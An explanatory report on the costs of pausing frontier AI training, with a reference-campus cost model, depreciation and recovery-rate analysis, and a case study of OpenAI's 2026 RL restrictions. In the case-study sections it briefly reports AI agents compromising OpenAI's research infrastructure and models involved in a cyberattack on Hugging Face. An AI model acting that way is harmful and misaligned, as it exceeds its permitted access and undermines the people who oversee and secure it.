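# The economic cost of pausing frontier AI training: idle and repurposed data centers

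## What a training pause stops and which costs continue

A training pause is a period in which AI developers stop building or improving their most capable models, either by choice or under a government order. Advocates usually want a pause for safety, to allow time to study a model that has behaved dangerously or to work out how to control the next one. A pause stops frontier training, which takes place in large data centers full of accelerators, chips specialized for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips are expensive, companies have often committed to pay for them years ahead, and most of the payments continue when training stops. People disagree about how much a pause would cost. Some expect ruinous losses, some expect most of the machines to be put to other uses, and some think the developers' finances would improve.

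### What a lab does with its machines

A lab such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude) uses accelerators mainly for frontier training, smaller experiments, and inference. Frontier training includes large runs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on its scores. Smaller experiments test ideas before anyone commits to a big run. Inference, which customers pay for, means running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. One site can do all three. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry's chips and spending, defines an AI data center by its specialized hardware and its common owner or operator, whether it is training models or serving customers.

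The split of computing between research and serving customers varies by company. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, and that the research share was larger in 2024. Anthropic devoted a larger share to research, spending $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI inferred the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%. In the first half of 2026, under a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

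Most research computing goes to work other than the big training runs, so a training pause would not necessarily idle half or two thirds of a lab's computing. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about $500 million of it went into the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that were never released. Final runs were also a minority of research computing at two smaller Chinese developers, at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, based on totals from their stock-market filings.

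OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. On those numbers, a rule against final runs alone would have affected about 7% of the company's computing spending, and a rule against all research and training about 74%. A pause on frontier training would fall somewhere between the two, since it would also stop big runs that never lead to a release. Its exact share is hard to estimate because labs rarely disclose how they allocate their computing, and the 2024 figures come from a much smaller industry. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

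### Who owns what

AI labs have mostly rented their computing capacity. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing in 2024, and Anthropic gets most of its capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the Nvidia GPUs it rents out, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The cloud company usually buys and installs the chips and related gear, which Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, estimates make up around 80% of a data center's cost.

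Anthropic has begun to change this with a program called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic signs a lease and in some cases buys the chips itself. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years before interest, or about $2.1 billion a month if Anthropic paid it evenly. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's build-out, so lenders also have a stake. A power company sells electricity to the site.

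Any of these parties could lose money in a pause, depending on the contracts. In Anthropic's case, the lab itself would bear most of the loss. Tully counts $630 billion in infrastructure agreements in Anthropic's share prospectus, and 70% of them by value require the company to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

### Three different pauses

People use the word "pause" for at least three quite different events.

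In a single-lab pause, one developer suspends training of one class of model while its rivals carry on. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Customers keep their service, smaller experiments can continue, and the lab only has to find work for its own spare machines. It also loses ground to competitors, a loss that isn't included in data-center bills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic would slow its frontier work only if the whole industry did, and lists this among the main points of the company's prospectus.

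In a coordinated pause, all leading developers stop frontier training together but keep serving customers. The competitive loss mostly disappears, but far more capacity must be put to other uses at once. Even so, a large part of the world's AI hardware would be used as before. Epoch AI estimates the global stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) and finds that the frontier labs use only a minority of it.

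In a full shutdown, operators switch off large clusters. Inference stops along with training, so customers lose a service they were paying for, and operators cannot use the machines for other work.

For any one machine, the payments that continue are much the same in all three cases. The cases differ in what other work the machine may do and in how many other machines are available for that work.

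### Fixed costs, avoidable costs and the reference campus

The fixed monthly bill is what someone must pay or write off for computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it. An avoidable cost is one that stops when the machines stop. Electricity is the clearest example, though some of that cost may continue because of cooling, lighting and contractual minimums.

Published figures for these costs are variously given in dollars per chip-hour, per contract, per company or per quarter. To let readers compare them and check whether a claimed loss is the right size, this report uses a common unit, a reference campus. This is an AI data center with one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electrical capacity for its computing equipment. Its costs come from Epoch AI's model of a typical US site that a giant cloud company owns, runs and fills with Nvidia GB200 systems.

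A 1-gigawatt campus costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To combine these into one annual cost, the model spreads the upfront cost over the life of each asset and includes a return on capital. Every $1 billion of servers and networking adds about $240 million a year, and every $1 billion of buildings, which last longer, adds about $130 million. Including operating costs, the total is $8.5 billion a year ($8.5 million per megawatt), or $708 million a month.

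Electricity is a smaller part of that than many people expect. The computing equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, the site draws 1.14 units of power for each unit the equipment uses, and the price is 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Multiplied out over a year, that is about $590 million, or $49 million a month. Servers account for 60% of the total cost, which leaves the monthly bill looking like this:

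| Part of the bill | $ million a month | Does it stop with the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 425 | No |
| Networking, buildings and other capital | 208 | No |
| Electricity | 49 | Mostly |
| Maintenance, site staff, land, taxes, water | 26 | Little of it |
| Total | 708 | |

If all electricity costs are avoidable, the reference campus has fixed costs of about $660 million a month, excluding the salaries of the lab's researchers.

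That number depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. With a life of three years the annual total rises to about $13 billion, and with seven years it falls to $7 billion, so the full monthly cost could be anywhere from about $580 million to $1.1 billion. It also depends on what "gigawatt" measures. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads take part of the supply. Mixing the two definitions therefore creates an error of almost a third.

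For a sense of scale, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. That is $3.3 billion a month, or what four or five reference campuses would cost their owners. (The physical capacity behind it is probably smaller, since rent includes the supplier's profit.)

### Measuring what other work recovers

When training stops, the owner or tenant can look for replacement work, such as more inference, scientific computing, or a sublease. The recovery rate is the share of the fixed monthly bill that this work covers after its own expenses.

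recovery rate = (replacement revenue − its running cost) / fixed monthly bill

What remains, together with the expense of getting training going again spread over the length of the pause, is the unrecovered cost per month.

unrecovered cost = fixed monthly bill × (1 − recovery rate) + restart cost / months paused

If a data center has fixed costs of $100 a month, and replacement work brings in $60 a month but costs $10 to run, the work covers $50 of the fixed costs, a recovery rate of 50%. A one-time restart cost of $12 adds $4 a month over a three-month pause, bringing the unrecovered cost to $54 a month. Over a year-long pause it adds $1 a month, for a total of $51. At the reference campus, a 50% recovery rate would leave about $330 million a month unrecovered, before any restart cost.

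The running cost has to be subtracted from what a job pays because working machines use electricity that idle machines would have saved. The owner of an existing campus gains from any job that pays more than this running cost, even if it covers little of the fixed bill. A job that paid $100 million a month and added only the normal electricity bill would leave the owner $51 million a month better off than having no job. That is just 8% of the fixed bill, so a company that built a campus for such work would go bankrupt, but an owner who already has the campus should still take the job. Low prices alone are therefore a poor reason to expect data centers to sit idle.

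The bill in the formula should cover only the capacity that the pause frees. If frontier training used a third of a campus, the starting figure is $220 million a month, and inference already running on the other two thirds does not count as recovery.

### Whose loss, and how often to count it

A private cost is what one party loses, while the cost to society is the combined loss to everyone. The two can differ greatly because many payments during a pause only move money from one party to another.

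When a pause leaves rented GPUs unused, either the lab or the cloud company loses the rent, depending on their contract. In the default example of SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool from a chip-industry research firm, a customer pays between $5.5 million and $7.0 million a month for a cluster of 4,096 GPUs, depending on the provider, and over 90% of that is for GPU time. If a lab on the cheapest terms leaves the cluster idle and keeps paying, it wastes $5.5 million a month while the cloud company is paid as usual. If the contract lets the lab leave, the lab saves that money and the cloud company loses the income. An estimate that adds the lab's wasted rent to the cloud company's lost income reaches $11 million a month because it counts the same rent twice. Adding a lender's missed interest to its borrower's missed rent is also double counting.

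Society's loss is the value of the work the idle machines would have done, less the electricity and upkeep saved. The construction money has been spent with or without a pause. Rent is a reasonable estimate of the value of that work when the chip market is functioning, but the training might have been worth much more than the rent, or less than nothing if it would have produced a dangerous model. Neither formula accounts for this. A lab's private recovery rate can also overstate what society recovers, because a paused lab that fills its machines by taking customers from another cloud provider leaves that provider's machines idle.

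The other common error is to count both depreciation and the income lost while a machine is idle. If a machine costs $60, lasts 60 months and, ignoring interest, earns $1 a month after expenses, six idle months produce $6 of depreciation and $6 of missed rental income. These are the same loss, because that income would have paid back the purchase price. Adding them gives $12, and by that method a machine idle for its whole life would lose its owner $120, twice what it cost. The $425 million a month for servers at the reference campus is their purchase price spread out in the same way, so the rent they might have earned cannot be added to it.

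If a pause leaves chips less valuable after it ends, for example because demand for training has permanently shrunk, the owner also loses earnings in later months. That drop in value belongs in the cost estimate too, unless the estimate already counts the lost rent for those months.

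## The view that idle clusters lose money every day

People who expect a pause to be ruinous base their argument on the short working life of AI chips. A data center's building can last for decades, but an accelerator earns most of its income in its first few years, before newer chips can do the same work more cheaply. It goes out of date whether or not anyone uses it. A truck left idle for three months avoids three months of wear, so its owner can keep it longer, but an owner who expected four years of work from a chip loses a sixteenth of that time if it sits idle for three months.

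A training pause might also idle the most valuable chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, assumes that owners first use a new generation of chips for training and later move it to inference. If that is typical, a pause would affect new machines, which have the most income still ahead of them.

### Lee's estimate of $1.3 million to $1.5 million a day

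In September 2026, Dean Lee estimated that an idle cluster of 50,000 accelerators loses roughly $1.3 million to $1.5 million a day. Lee assumed that each accelerator costs $35,000 and has a useful life of 36 to 48 months.

Those inputs amount to straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the asset's life. The chips cost $1.75 billion. Over 48 months that is $36 million a month, or $1.2 million a day, and over 36 months it is $49 million a month, or $1.6 million a day. Lee's range is a little narrower and corresponds to chip lives of about 38 to 44 months.

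The inputs leave out the server, network, building and power supply that a chip needs to run, as well as the return that the money tied up in all of these could have earned elsewhere. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, from the investment firm Wing VC, gives a fuller hardware price. It puts the deployed cost of an NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia system that links 72 GPUs, at $5.68 million. That is about $79,000 per GPU, more than twice Lee's price. Straight-line depreciation on one rack is $95,000 a month over a five-year life, or $158,000 a month over three years.

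At the default rates in SemiAnalysis's calculator, renting 50,000 GPUs would cost $68 million to $85 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that power use per chip, Lee's cluster would fill about a tenth of a one-gigawatt campus.

| Basis for the estimate | $ million a month for 50,000 accelerators |
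|---|---|
| Lee's inputs (chips only, lives of 48 and 36 months) | 36–49 |
| Wing VC (deployed racks, lives of five and three years) | 66–110 |
| SemiAnalysis (rent, including electricity and the supplier's profit) | 68–85 |
| A tenth of the reference campus (all costs) | 71 |

The full cost of Lee's cluster is therefore probably closer to $70 million or $80 million a month than to $40 million. Lee also counts no income from other work, so the estimated loss is for a recovery rate of zero.

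Even the higher figure, $80 million, is small compared with the largest labs' spending. It is about 2.4% of Anthropic's computing bill, which averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. The figure of millions of dollars a day is for a cluster of 50,000 accelerators, which is no longer very large.

### The capital lines of the reference campus

The reference campus cost $38 billion, with about $24 billion spent on servers and networking and about $14 billion on buildings, cooling and power equipment. This is the only split that fits both Epoch AI's figures for yearly charges (24 cents per dollar of servers and networking, 13 cents per dollar of buildings) and the $7.6 billion left in the campus's yearly bill after subtracting operating costs.

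A newer estimate gives a similar split. In October 2026, the brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $39.5 billion with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, according to Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese-language column on foreign research. Computing systems account for $26.8 billion, land and buildings for $4.5 billion, electrical equipment for $3.2 billion, cooling for $1.8 billion, and other mechanical and electrical plant for $3.2 billion. With the older GB200 systems that the reference campus uses, the total is $36.5 billion.

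Bernstein's figures, however, are for a gigawatt of power entering the site, while the reference campus has a gigawatt for its computing equipment alone. Bernstein assumes that a site draws 1.15 watts for each watt its computing equipment uses, so matching the campus means multiplying by 1.15. This raises the GB200 figure to $42 billion, about a tenth more than the $38 billion used here, and the Vera Rubin figure to $45 billion.

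These price estimates change quickly. In June, Bernstein put a Vera Rubin site at $47.3 billion per gigawatt, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October it had cut its estimate for a rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, largely because it expected cheaper memory and less storage in each rack. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, also gave a figure of up to $47 billion in June. That figure shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because its rack price, number of racks and electricity bill are the same as Bernstein's.

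Straight-line depreciation is again the simplest way to turn a purchase price into a monthly cost. If the servers and networking last four years, their $24 billion price comes to $500 million a month. The buildings and power equipment last longer, and their $14 billion price adds $78 million a month over 15 years.

Straight-line depreciation treats money as free. Investors want a return on the $38 billion until the campus has paid it back, and the usual way to include this is to find the level annual payment that returns the purchase price plus that return over the asset's life. For an annual rate of return r and a life of n years:

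annual charge = purchase price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a 10% return and a four-year life, the fraction is 0.315. The servers and networking then cost $7.6 billion a year, or $631 million a month, instead of $500 million. For buildings, a 10% return and a 15-year life give a yearly charge of 13 cents per dollar, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

| Life of servers and networking | Their depreciation | Depreciation of buildings and power | Cost of capital at 10% | Total, $ million a month |
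|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 667 | 78 | 213 | 958 |
| 4 years | 500 | 78 | 206 | 784 |
| 6 years | 333 | 78 | 202 | 613 |

The capital costs in the reference campus's bill total $633 million a month. At a 10% return, that corresponds to a chip life of just over five and a half years.

Chip life affects the total more than any other assumption. Compared with a four-year life, a three-year life adds $173 million a month and a six-year life removes $172 million. Cutting the required return from 10% to 6%, the inflation-adjusted rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use for large technology companies, saves $87 million. Doubling the life of the buildings saves only about $30 million. A change in purchase price as large as Bernstein's revision between June and October would change the total by about $130 million, but the owner of a finished campus already knows what it paid, while nobody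 knows how long the chips will be worth running.

Bernstein itself simply divides the whole $39.5 billion by six years, which gives $6.6 billion a year, or $550 million a month. This overstates the annual cost of the buildings, which will outlast several generations of chips, but leaves out the return on capital, so the two errors partly cancel. On the same assumptions as the four-year row of the table, a campus with a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment would have capital costs of about $970 million a month. The sums at stake therefore grow as owners install newer systems, even though each chip does more.

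Hardware also accounts for most of the cost in a model from the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft. In *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues simulated data centers over 15 years, with growing demand and new chips, to find out when owners should replace their machines. Computing equipment makes up 60–70% of the annual cost, according to *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026), Nexithon Technologies' summary of the work. At the reference campus, servers and networking make up 68%.

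The share is so high because servers cost far more than electricity. The model's example is a 10-megawatt site with roughly 500 servers at about $375,000 each. Spread over five years, the servers cost $37.5 million a year, while the site's electricity, at the low prices in the model, costs less than $3 million. Stojkovic and colleagues built the model for inference, using publicly available prices, and caution that its comparisons are more reliable than its dollar totals. But training sites use much the same hardware, and only a very large error could reverse a ratio of more than ten to one.

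### How long a chip stays useful

Companies choose the useful life they assign to equipment in their accounts, and their choices vary. According to Bernstein's October list, as given by Eastmoney, Google writes off servers and networking equipment over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five, and Microsoft over two to six, depending on the type. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs and so depends on them more than the others do, uses six. Amazon also used six until the start of 2025, when it shortened the assumed life of part of its fleet, citing the pace of AI development as a reason.

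Critics object that long depreciation lives overstate profits. Depreciation on the reference campus's $24 billion of servers and networking is $6 billion a year over a four-year life and $4 billion a year over a six-year life. Choosing six years therefore adds $2 billion to pre-tax profit in each of the first four years, although the machines earn no more revenue. The company must then record $4 billion of expense in each of years five and six, when the chips may be worth little. The investor Michael Burry made this accusation against the large cloud companies in November 2025.

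The choice of accounting life doesn't change the cash a company has spent or what its chips could earn, so it doesn't affect the real cost of a pause, but it does affect estimates of that cost. Epoch AI based its server life partly on the cloud companies' own disclosures, so its cost estimate for the reference campus relies on the assumption that critics dispute. If four years is more accurate, the estimate's capital costs are about $150 million a month too low.

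The economic question is how fast a chip's earning power falls, and the case for a rapid fall is that competitors can soon buy better chips. Nvidia and its rivals now release a new generation about every year, while makers of ordinary processors take two or three years. Stojkovic and colleagues show that peak computing speed per Nvidia data-center GPU rose almost twelvefold between 2016 and 2025. Several better chips can therefore come out before an owner has finished paying for the first.

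Bernstein's numbers allow a rough calculation of how much a new generation of racks lowers the value of the last. A GB200 rack costs about $4.13 million and has a stated peak speed of 720 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). A Vera Rubin rack costs $7.52 million and has a peak speed of 2,520 petaflops. The older rack therefore costs about $5,700 per petaflop and the newer one about $3,000. On peak speed alone, a buyer who could readily get Vera Rubin racks would pay only about $2.1 million for a new GB200 rack, roughly half its price. But real programs rarely reach peak speed, and few buyers can readily get the newest racks. While buyers wait for them, older racks can rent for more than this comparison suggests.

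Direct tests also show that old chips remain useful for some jobs. Stojkovic and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3 models on five types of Nvidia GPU of different ages. Small models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), still ran efficiently on the older chips. Models with 70 billion or more parameters were limited by memory speed and computing power, and some would not fit in an old chip's memory. The model's design also matters. A V100, one of the older GPUs in the test, was 7.7 times slower than an H200 on a small Llama model but only 3.6 times slower on a model of similar size with a different architecture.

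So a chip can keep working for six years and still lose most of its value in three or four, because it moves to lower-paying work as it ages. This means CoreWeave may be right that a GPU will have a paying customer in its sixth year, and its critics may also be right that this customer will pay far less than the first one did.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. They expect monthly income to fall, possibly into the tens of millions, before the owner replaces the chips after four years. They base this forecast on past prices of older chips and warn that the decline may not repeat, since rents depend on the supply of and demand for computing, which are both hard to predict.

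Suppose monthly income falls by 29% a year, from $200 million to $50 million over the four years. The chips then earn 39% of their lifetime income in the first year and only 14% in the last, while straight-line depreciation assigns 25% to each year. An idle month in the first year costs almost three times as much as one in the last. Lee's method, which charges the same for every month, would understate the loss on a new cluster by about a third and overstate it on an old one.

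### Why a late opening differs from an idle site

The Carnegie study contains the best-documented estimate of what lost time costs a data center, although it concerns late openings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt US site over 12 years and estimated that opening a year late would cost its owner $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. A three-month delay would cost $178 million, and an 18-month delay would cost $877 million.

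Scaled up tenfold to the size of the reference campus, the three-month figure is about $590 million a month, close to the $633 million total for the campus's capital lines. The two numbers measure different things, so their closeness is mostly coincidence and doesn't confirm either one.

A delayed site usually has no chips in it, because they typically arrive at the end of construction. Chips are the most expensive part, so the owner still has most of its money and will get the full working life of whatever it buys later. The main loss is that all future profits come later. The study discounts those profits at 6% a year, so a one-year delay cuts their present value by 5.7%, which is nearly all of the estimated loss. The dollar figure is large because the study values the site at about $10 billion, including its estimated worth after the 12 years. The same delay would cost much less if rents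 were lower.

The chips at an idle site are already installed, and they lose value every month. If the Carnegie site opened on time, reached full capacity, and then stood empty for three months, it would forgo close to $600 million in revenue, less a small saving on electricity. That is more than three times the loss from opening three months late. The owner could recover some of this by retiring the chips three months later than planned, but by then they would be old and rent for less. At $50 million a month, the extra three months would bring in $150 million, leaving a net loss of around $450 million.

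The delay estimate therefore supports the view that time is expensive, but it can't be used as an estimate of the cost of a pause. It would be more accurate for a campus still under construction when a pause began, provided the owner could postpone the delivery of its chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this to become harder as operators sign longer contracts with chip designers and delivery dates become fixed. Chips could then sit unused in warehouses, losing value.

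### Is the money already spent?

One objection to these figures is that they count a sunk cost. The owner bought the chips before the pause and cannot get the money back, and economists advise people to ignore such costs when they make decisions. Depreciation only records the old purchase in installments, and a company records the same amount each month whether its machines are training a model or idle. On this reasoning, a pause costs only whatever new spending it causes.

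The objection is right that the purchase price is a sunk cost. Whether an owner paid $35,000 or $79,000 for each accelerator has no bearing on what it loses by switching them off in January. But the owner does lose whatever the chips would have produced that month, when it could have rented them out, sold them, or used them itself. This loss is not a sunk cost, because that month of use was still available when the pause began.

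Current prices are enough to measure this, with no reference to the original one:

monthly cost of holding a chip = fall in its resale price + one month's return on today's resale price

Suppose a chip would sell for $20,000 today and $19,400 in a month. An owner who keeps it for the month loses $600 in resale value and the $167 that $20,000 could have earned at 10% a year, or $767 in total. If the chip could also bring in $1,000 a month in rent after electricity, the owner would gain $233 by renting it out and lose $767 by leaving it idle, so idleness would cost $1,000. If nobody would pay more than the price of the electricity, idleness would cost nothing extra. The owner would still lose $767, but the pause would not be the reason unless it had caused the lack of customers.

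Labs often use their chips for their own research and pay no rent on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore treat the market price of a chip-hour as an "imputed rent", the amount the user in effect pays itself. The same reasoning applies to a house whose owner lives in it. A lab that stops training gives up the use of chips it could have rented out, even if it never intended to.

Depreciation plus the cost of capital approximates that rent, but how closely depends on the market. Over a chip's life, rents have to roughly cover its cost, or companies would stop buying chips, but in any given month rent and cost can differ widely. Carnegie's estimate of nearly $200 million a month for 100 megawatts scales to about $2 billion a month for the reference campus, three times its fixed monthly bill. The estimate assumes $10 per hour for a GB200, based on the list price for customers who rent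 without a long commitment. SemiAnalysis's default cluster prices work out to about $1.80 to $2.15 per GPU-hour. The gap is partly due to the type of chip and partly to the length of the contract. At the lower rates, a campus of 500,000 GPUs would bring in roughly what it costs to own and run.

The fixed bill can understate an owner's loss from idle chips when chips are scarce, and it overstates the loss when there are too many. A coordinated pause might itself push rents down by putting a lot of capacity on the market at once.

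Debt weakens the sunk-cost objection in practice. An owner that borrowed to buy its chips still has to repay the loan. A pause does not change the repayments, but it removes the income that was going to cover them. Most of the large cloud companies have built mainly out of profits and could absorb a few bad months, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Oracle as one that has relied mainly on debt. If a heavily indebted owner's tenant stops paying, an idle quarter could mean default, while the same quarter would cost a richer company only a small part of its annual profit.

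## The view that most of the capacity would find other work

Lee's estimate assumes that a cluster taken off frontier training sits idle. The opposing view is that AI labs have more work than their chips can handle, so they would soon put the freed chips to other work. OpenAI argued this from its own experience in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how AI agents are changing the company's research. The report stated that under new controls "compute remains valuable and flexible" and moves to other uses within the research organization.

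This view is plausible because researchers at a large lab usually want to run more experiments than its computers can handle. OpenAI lists computing power as one of the limits on its progress. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) also help each researcher start more experiments. OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, even though it was restricting its most advanced model for most of that month. The company had much more computing power than in 2025, which probably explains part of the record.

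### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

The restrictions followed a July cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Models in RL training often need containers, which are sealed software environments, to run code while they attempt a task. OpenAI later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

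OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on August 18 but, as TechSpot pointed out, didn't say when the slowdown had started. The company's later account suggests the two weeks fell between July 20 and August 6. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued during the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

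OpenAI imposed new restrictions on August 7 because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy called for a pause in development. From then on, Astra could run only in higher-security research environments, and many Astra jobs had to wait until staff moved them there. OpenAI's largest planned frontier RL run was also still on hold on August 18, but this did not necessarily leave any chips idle, because a lab can use its machines for other work until a planned run begins.

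### The 85% offset

In the week after August 7, OpenAI's allocation of GPUs to RL workloads for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while its allocation to those for other models rose 17.2%, according to figures the company published. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI gave only percentages, but together they reveal how large the Astra work was. If a is Astra's share of the GPUs before August 7, then:

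0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

The left side is the rise in other work, and the right side is 85% of the fall in Astra work. Solving for a gives 0.255, so Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs. If the total before August 7 is set at 100, the changes look like this:

| RL workload | Before August 7 | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
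| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Total allocation therefore fell by only about 2%. Rounding has little effect on this result. If the true offset was between 80% and 90%, Astra's share was 24% to 27%, and the total fell by 1.4% to 3.2%.

If the reference campus had done nothing but RL, with the same mix of models, the August restrictions would have freed 15.1% of its capacity. That share has a fixed cost of about $100 million a month. Chips costing about $85 million a month would have moved to other models, leaving chips that cost about $15 million a month idle. If there had been no other work for the freed chips, the owner would have lost the whole $100 million a month.

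### Chips in use and money earned

OpenAI's figures are for allocated GPUs, meaning those reserved for a job. An allocated GPU can still be idle much of the time, so the figures don't measure how much work the chips did.

They also don't show what the work was worth. A fairer measure than revenue is what the lab would have been willing to pay for chips to do the replacement work. Measured by revenue, the recovery rate was zero, because nobody paid OpenAI for the extra experiments. That standard is too strict, because frontier training doesn't earn anything while it is running either, and both are investments in later models.

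That amount could well be less than the fixed bill. Researchers presumably give chips to their most valuable projects first, so the jobs that filled the gap in August were ones that had previously missed out. If v is the value of the replacement work, after electricity, as a fraction of the fixed bill for the chips it uses, then:

recovery rate = 0.85 × v

If the extra experiments were worth as much as the fixed cost of the chips they used, OpenAI recovered 85%. If they were worth half as much, it recovered 43%, and if they were worth a quarter as much, it recovered 21%. In the campus example, the unrecovered cost would be $15 million, $57 million or $78 million a month, respectively.

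Nobody has published an estimate of v. It is probably close to 1, or even higher, when chips are scarce, because a lab that can't get all the chips it wants has to turn down experiments that would be worth the rent. OpenAI appears to have been short of chips. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because customers were using Astra so heavily, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

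A pause can be expensive for a lab even if its chips stay busy. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no figure. A count of GPUs leaves out the cost of engineers' time and of a late model. Some of the engineering work belongs under restart costs in the formula for unrecovered cost. The rest went toward security improvements the company would probably have had to pay for eventually, even without a pause.

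### How far the August result generalizes

The comparison starts from an unusual week. RL computing had already dropped sharply after July 20, so the total held roughly steady in August at a reduced level, and teams were still adapting their jobs to the July restrictions. Some of the 17.2% rise may therefore have been old work that would have come back even without new limits on Astra. OpenAI cautiously describes the pattern as "consistent with substitution" and adds that researchers told colleagues they had found other uses for the chips.

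The share of freed chips that found some use could also have been higher than 85%. The figures cover only RL, so a chip that moved from Astra to serving customers, or to another kind of research, counts as lost.

The amount of capacity freed was also small compared with the work that could absorb it. Other models had three quarters of the GPUs, and a 20% increase in their allocation would have filled the gap completely. A pause that stops a larger share of a lab's computing requires much faster growth in whatever remains:

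| Share of computing that stops | Growth in remaining work needed to fill it |
|---|---|
| 7% (OpenAI's final training runs in 2024) | 8% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 74% (all of OpenAI's research and training in 2024) | 280% |

A lab could probably find 8% more work within days, but it would need many new customers or outside tenants to increase its inference almost fourfold that quickly. The August result is therefore better evidence about the effects of a narrow pause than of a broad one.

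August's restrictions cost little partly because the freed chips went to training other models, which a broader pause might forbid. People who want a pause to slow AI progress in general would see a high offset as a sign that the pause isn't working. It is good news for those who only want to keep one dangerous model out of an insecure environment, because the lab gives up little to do so. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem and says that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use computing that falls under new controls.

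A week is also too short to show what would happen over several months. Researchers may need more than a week to prepare new jobs, in which case the offset would rise at first. Later they might run out of experiments worth doing, though coding agents make that less likely than it used to be. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

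The agents also use computing themselves. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. If 1,000 researchers went from $600 a day to $7,000, they would use about $140 million more inference in a month of 22 working days. The fixed bill for a third of the reference campus is $220 million a month. The chips needed would cost less than $140 million if OpenAI's prices include a profit, but agents could still occupy a good part of the freed capacity. It is less clear whether their work would justify the expense.

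OpenAI is also the only lab that has published figures of this kind. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevent the misaligned behavior that might require such a pause. As a result, no second lab paused at the same time for comparison.

Even so, the result might hold fairly well in a coordinated pause that still allowed smaller experiments. Rents for spare chips might fall, but a lab would have as many unfinished experiments to run as before, whatever its rivals did with their machines.

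### The sharper fall in July

OpenAI's RL computing fell sharply after the July 20 shutdown of its container service, while teams rebuilt their workflows, according to the company. Other RL work did not fill the gap, although it did when OpenAI imposed restrictions in August.

The likely reason is that many projects shared the service. The August rules applied to one class of model, and researchers could move its chips to another. In July, the chips worked but the software around them was unavailable, so any RL job that needed containers had to stop, whichever model it was training. Researchers may have used the chips for work other than RL, which the measurements don't cover, so the July figures do not prove that the chips sat idle.

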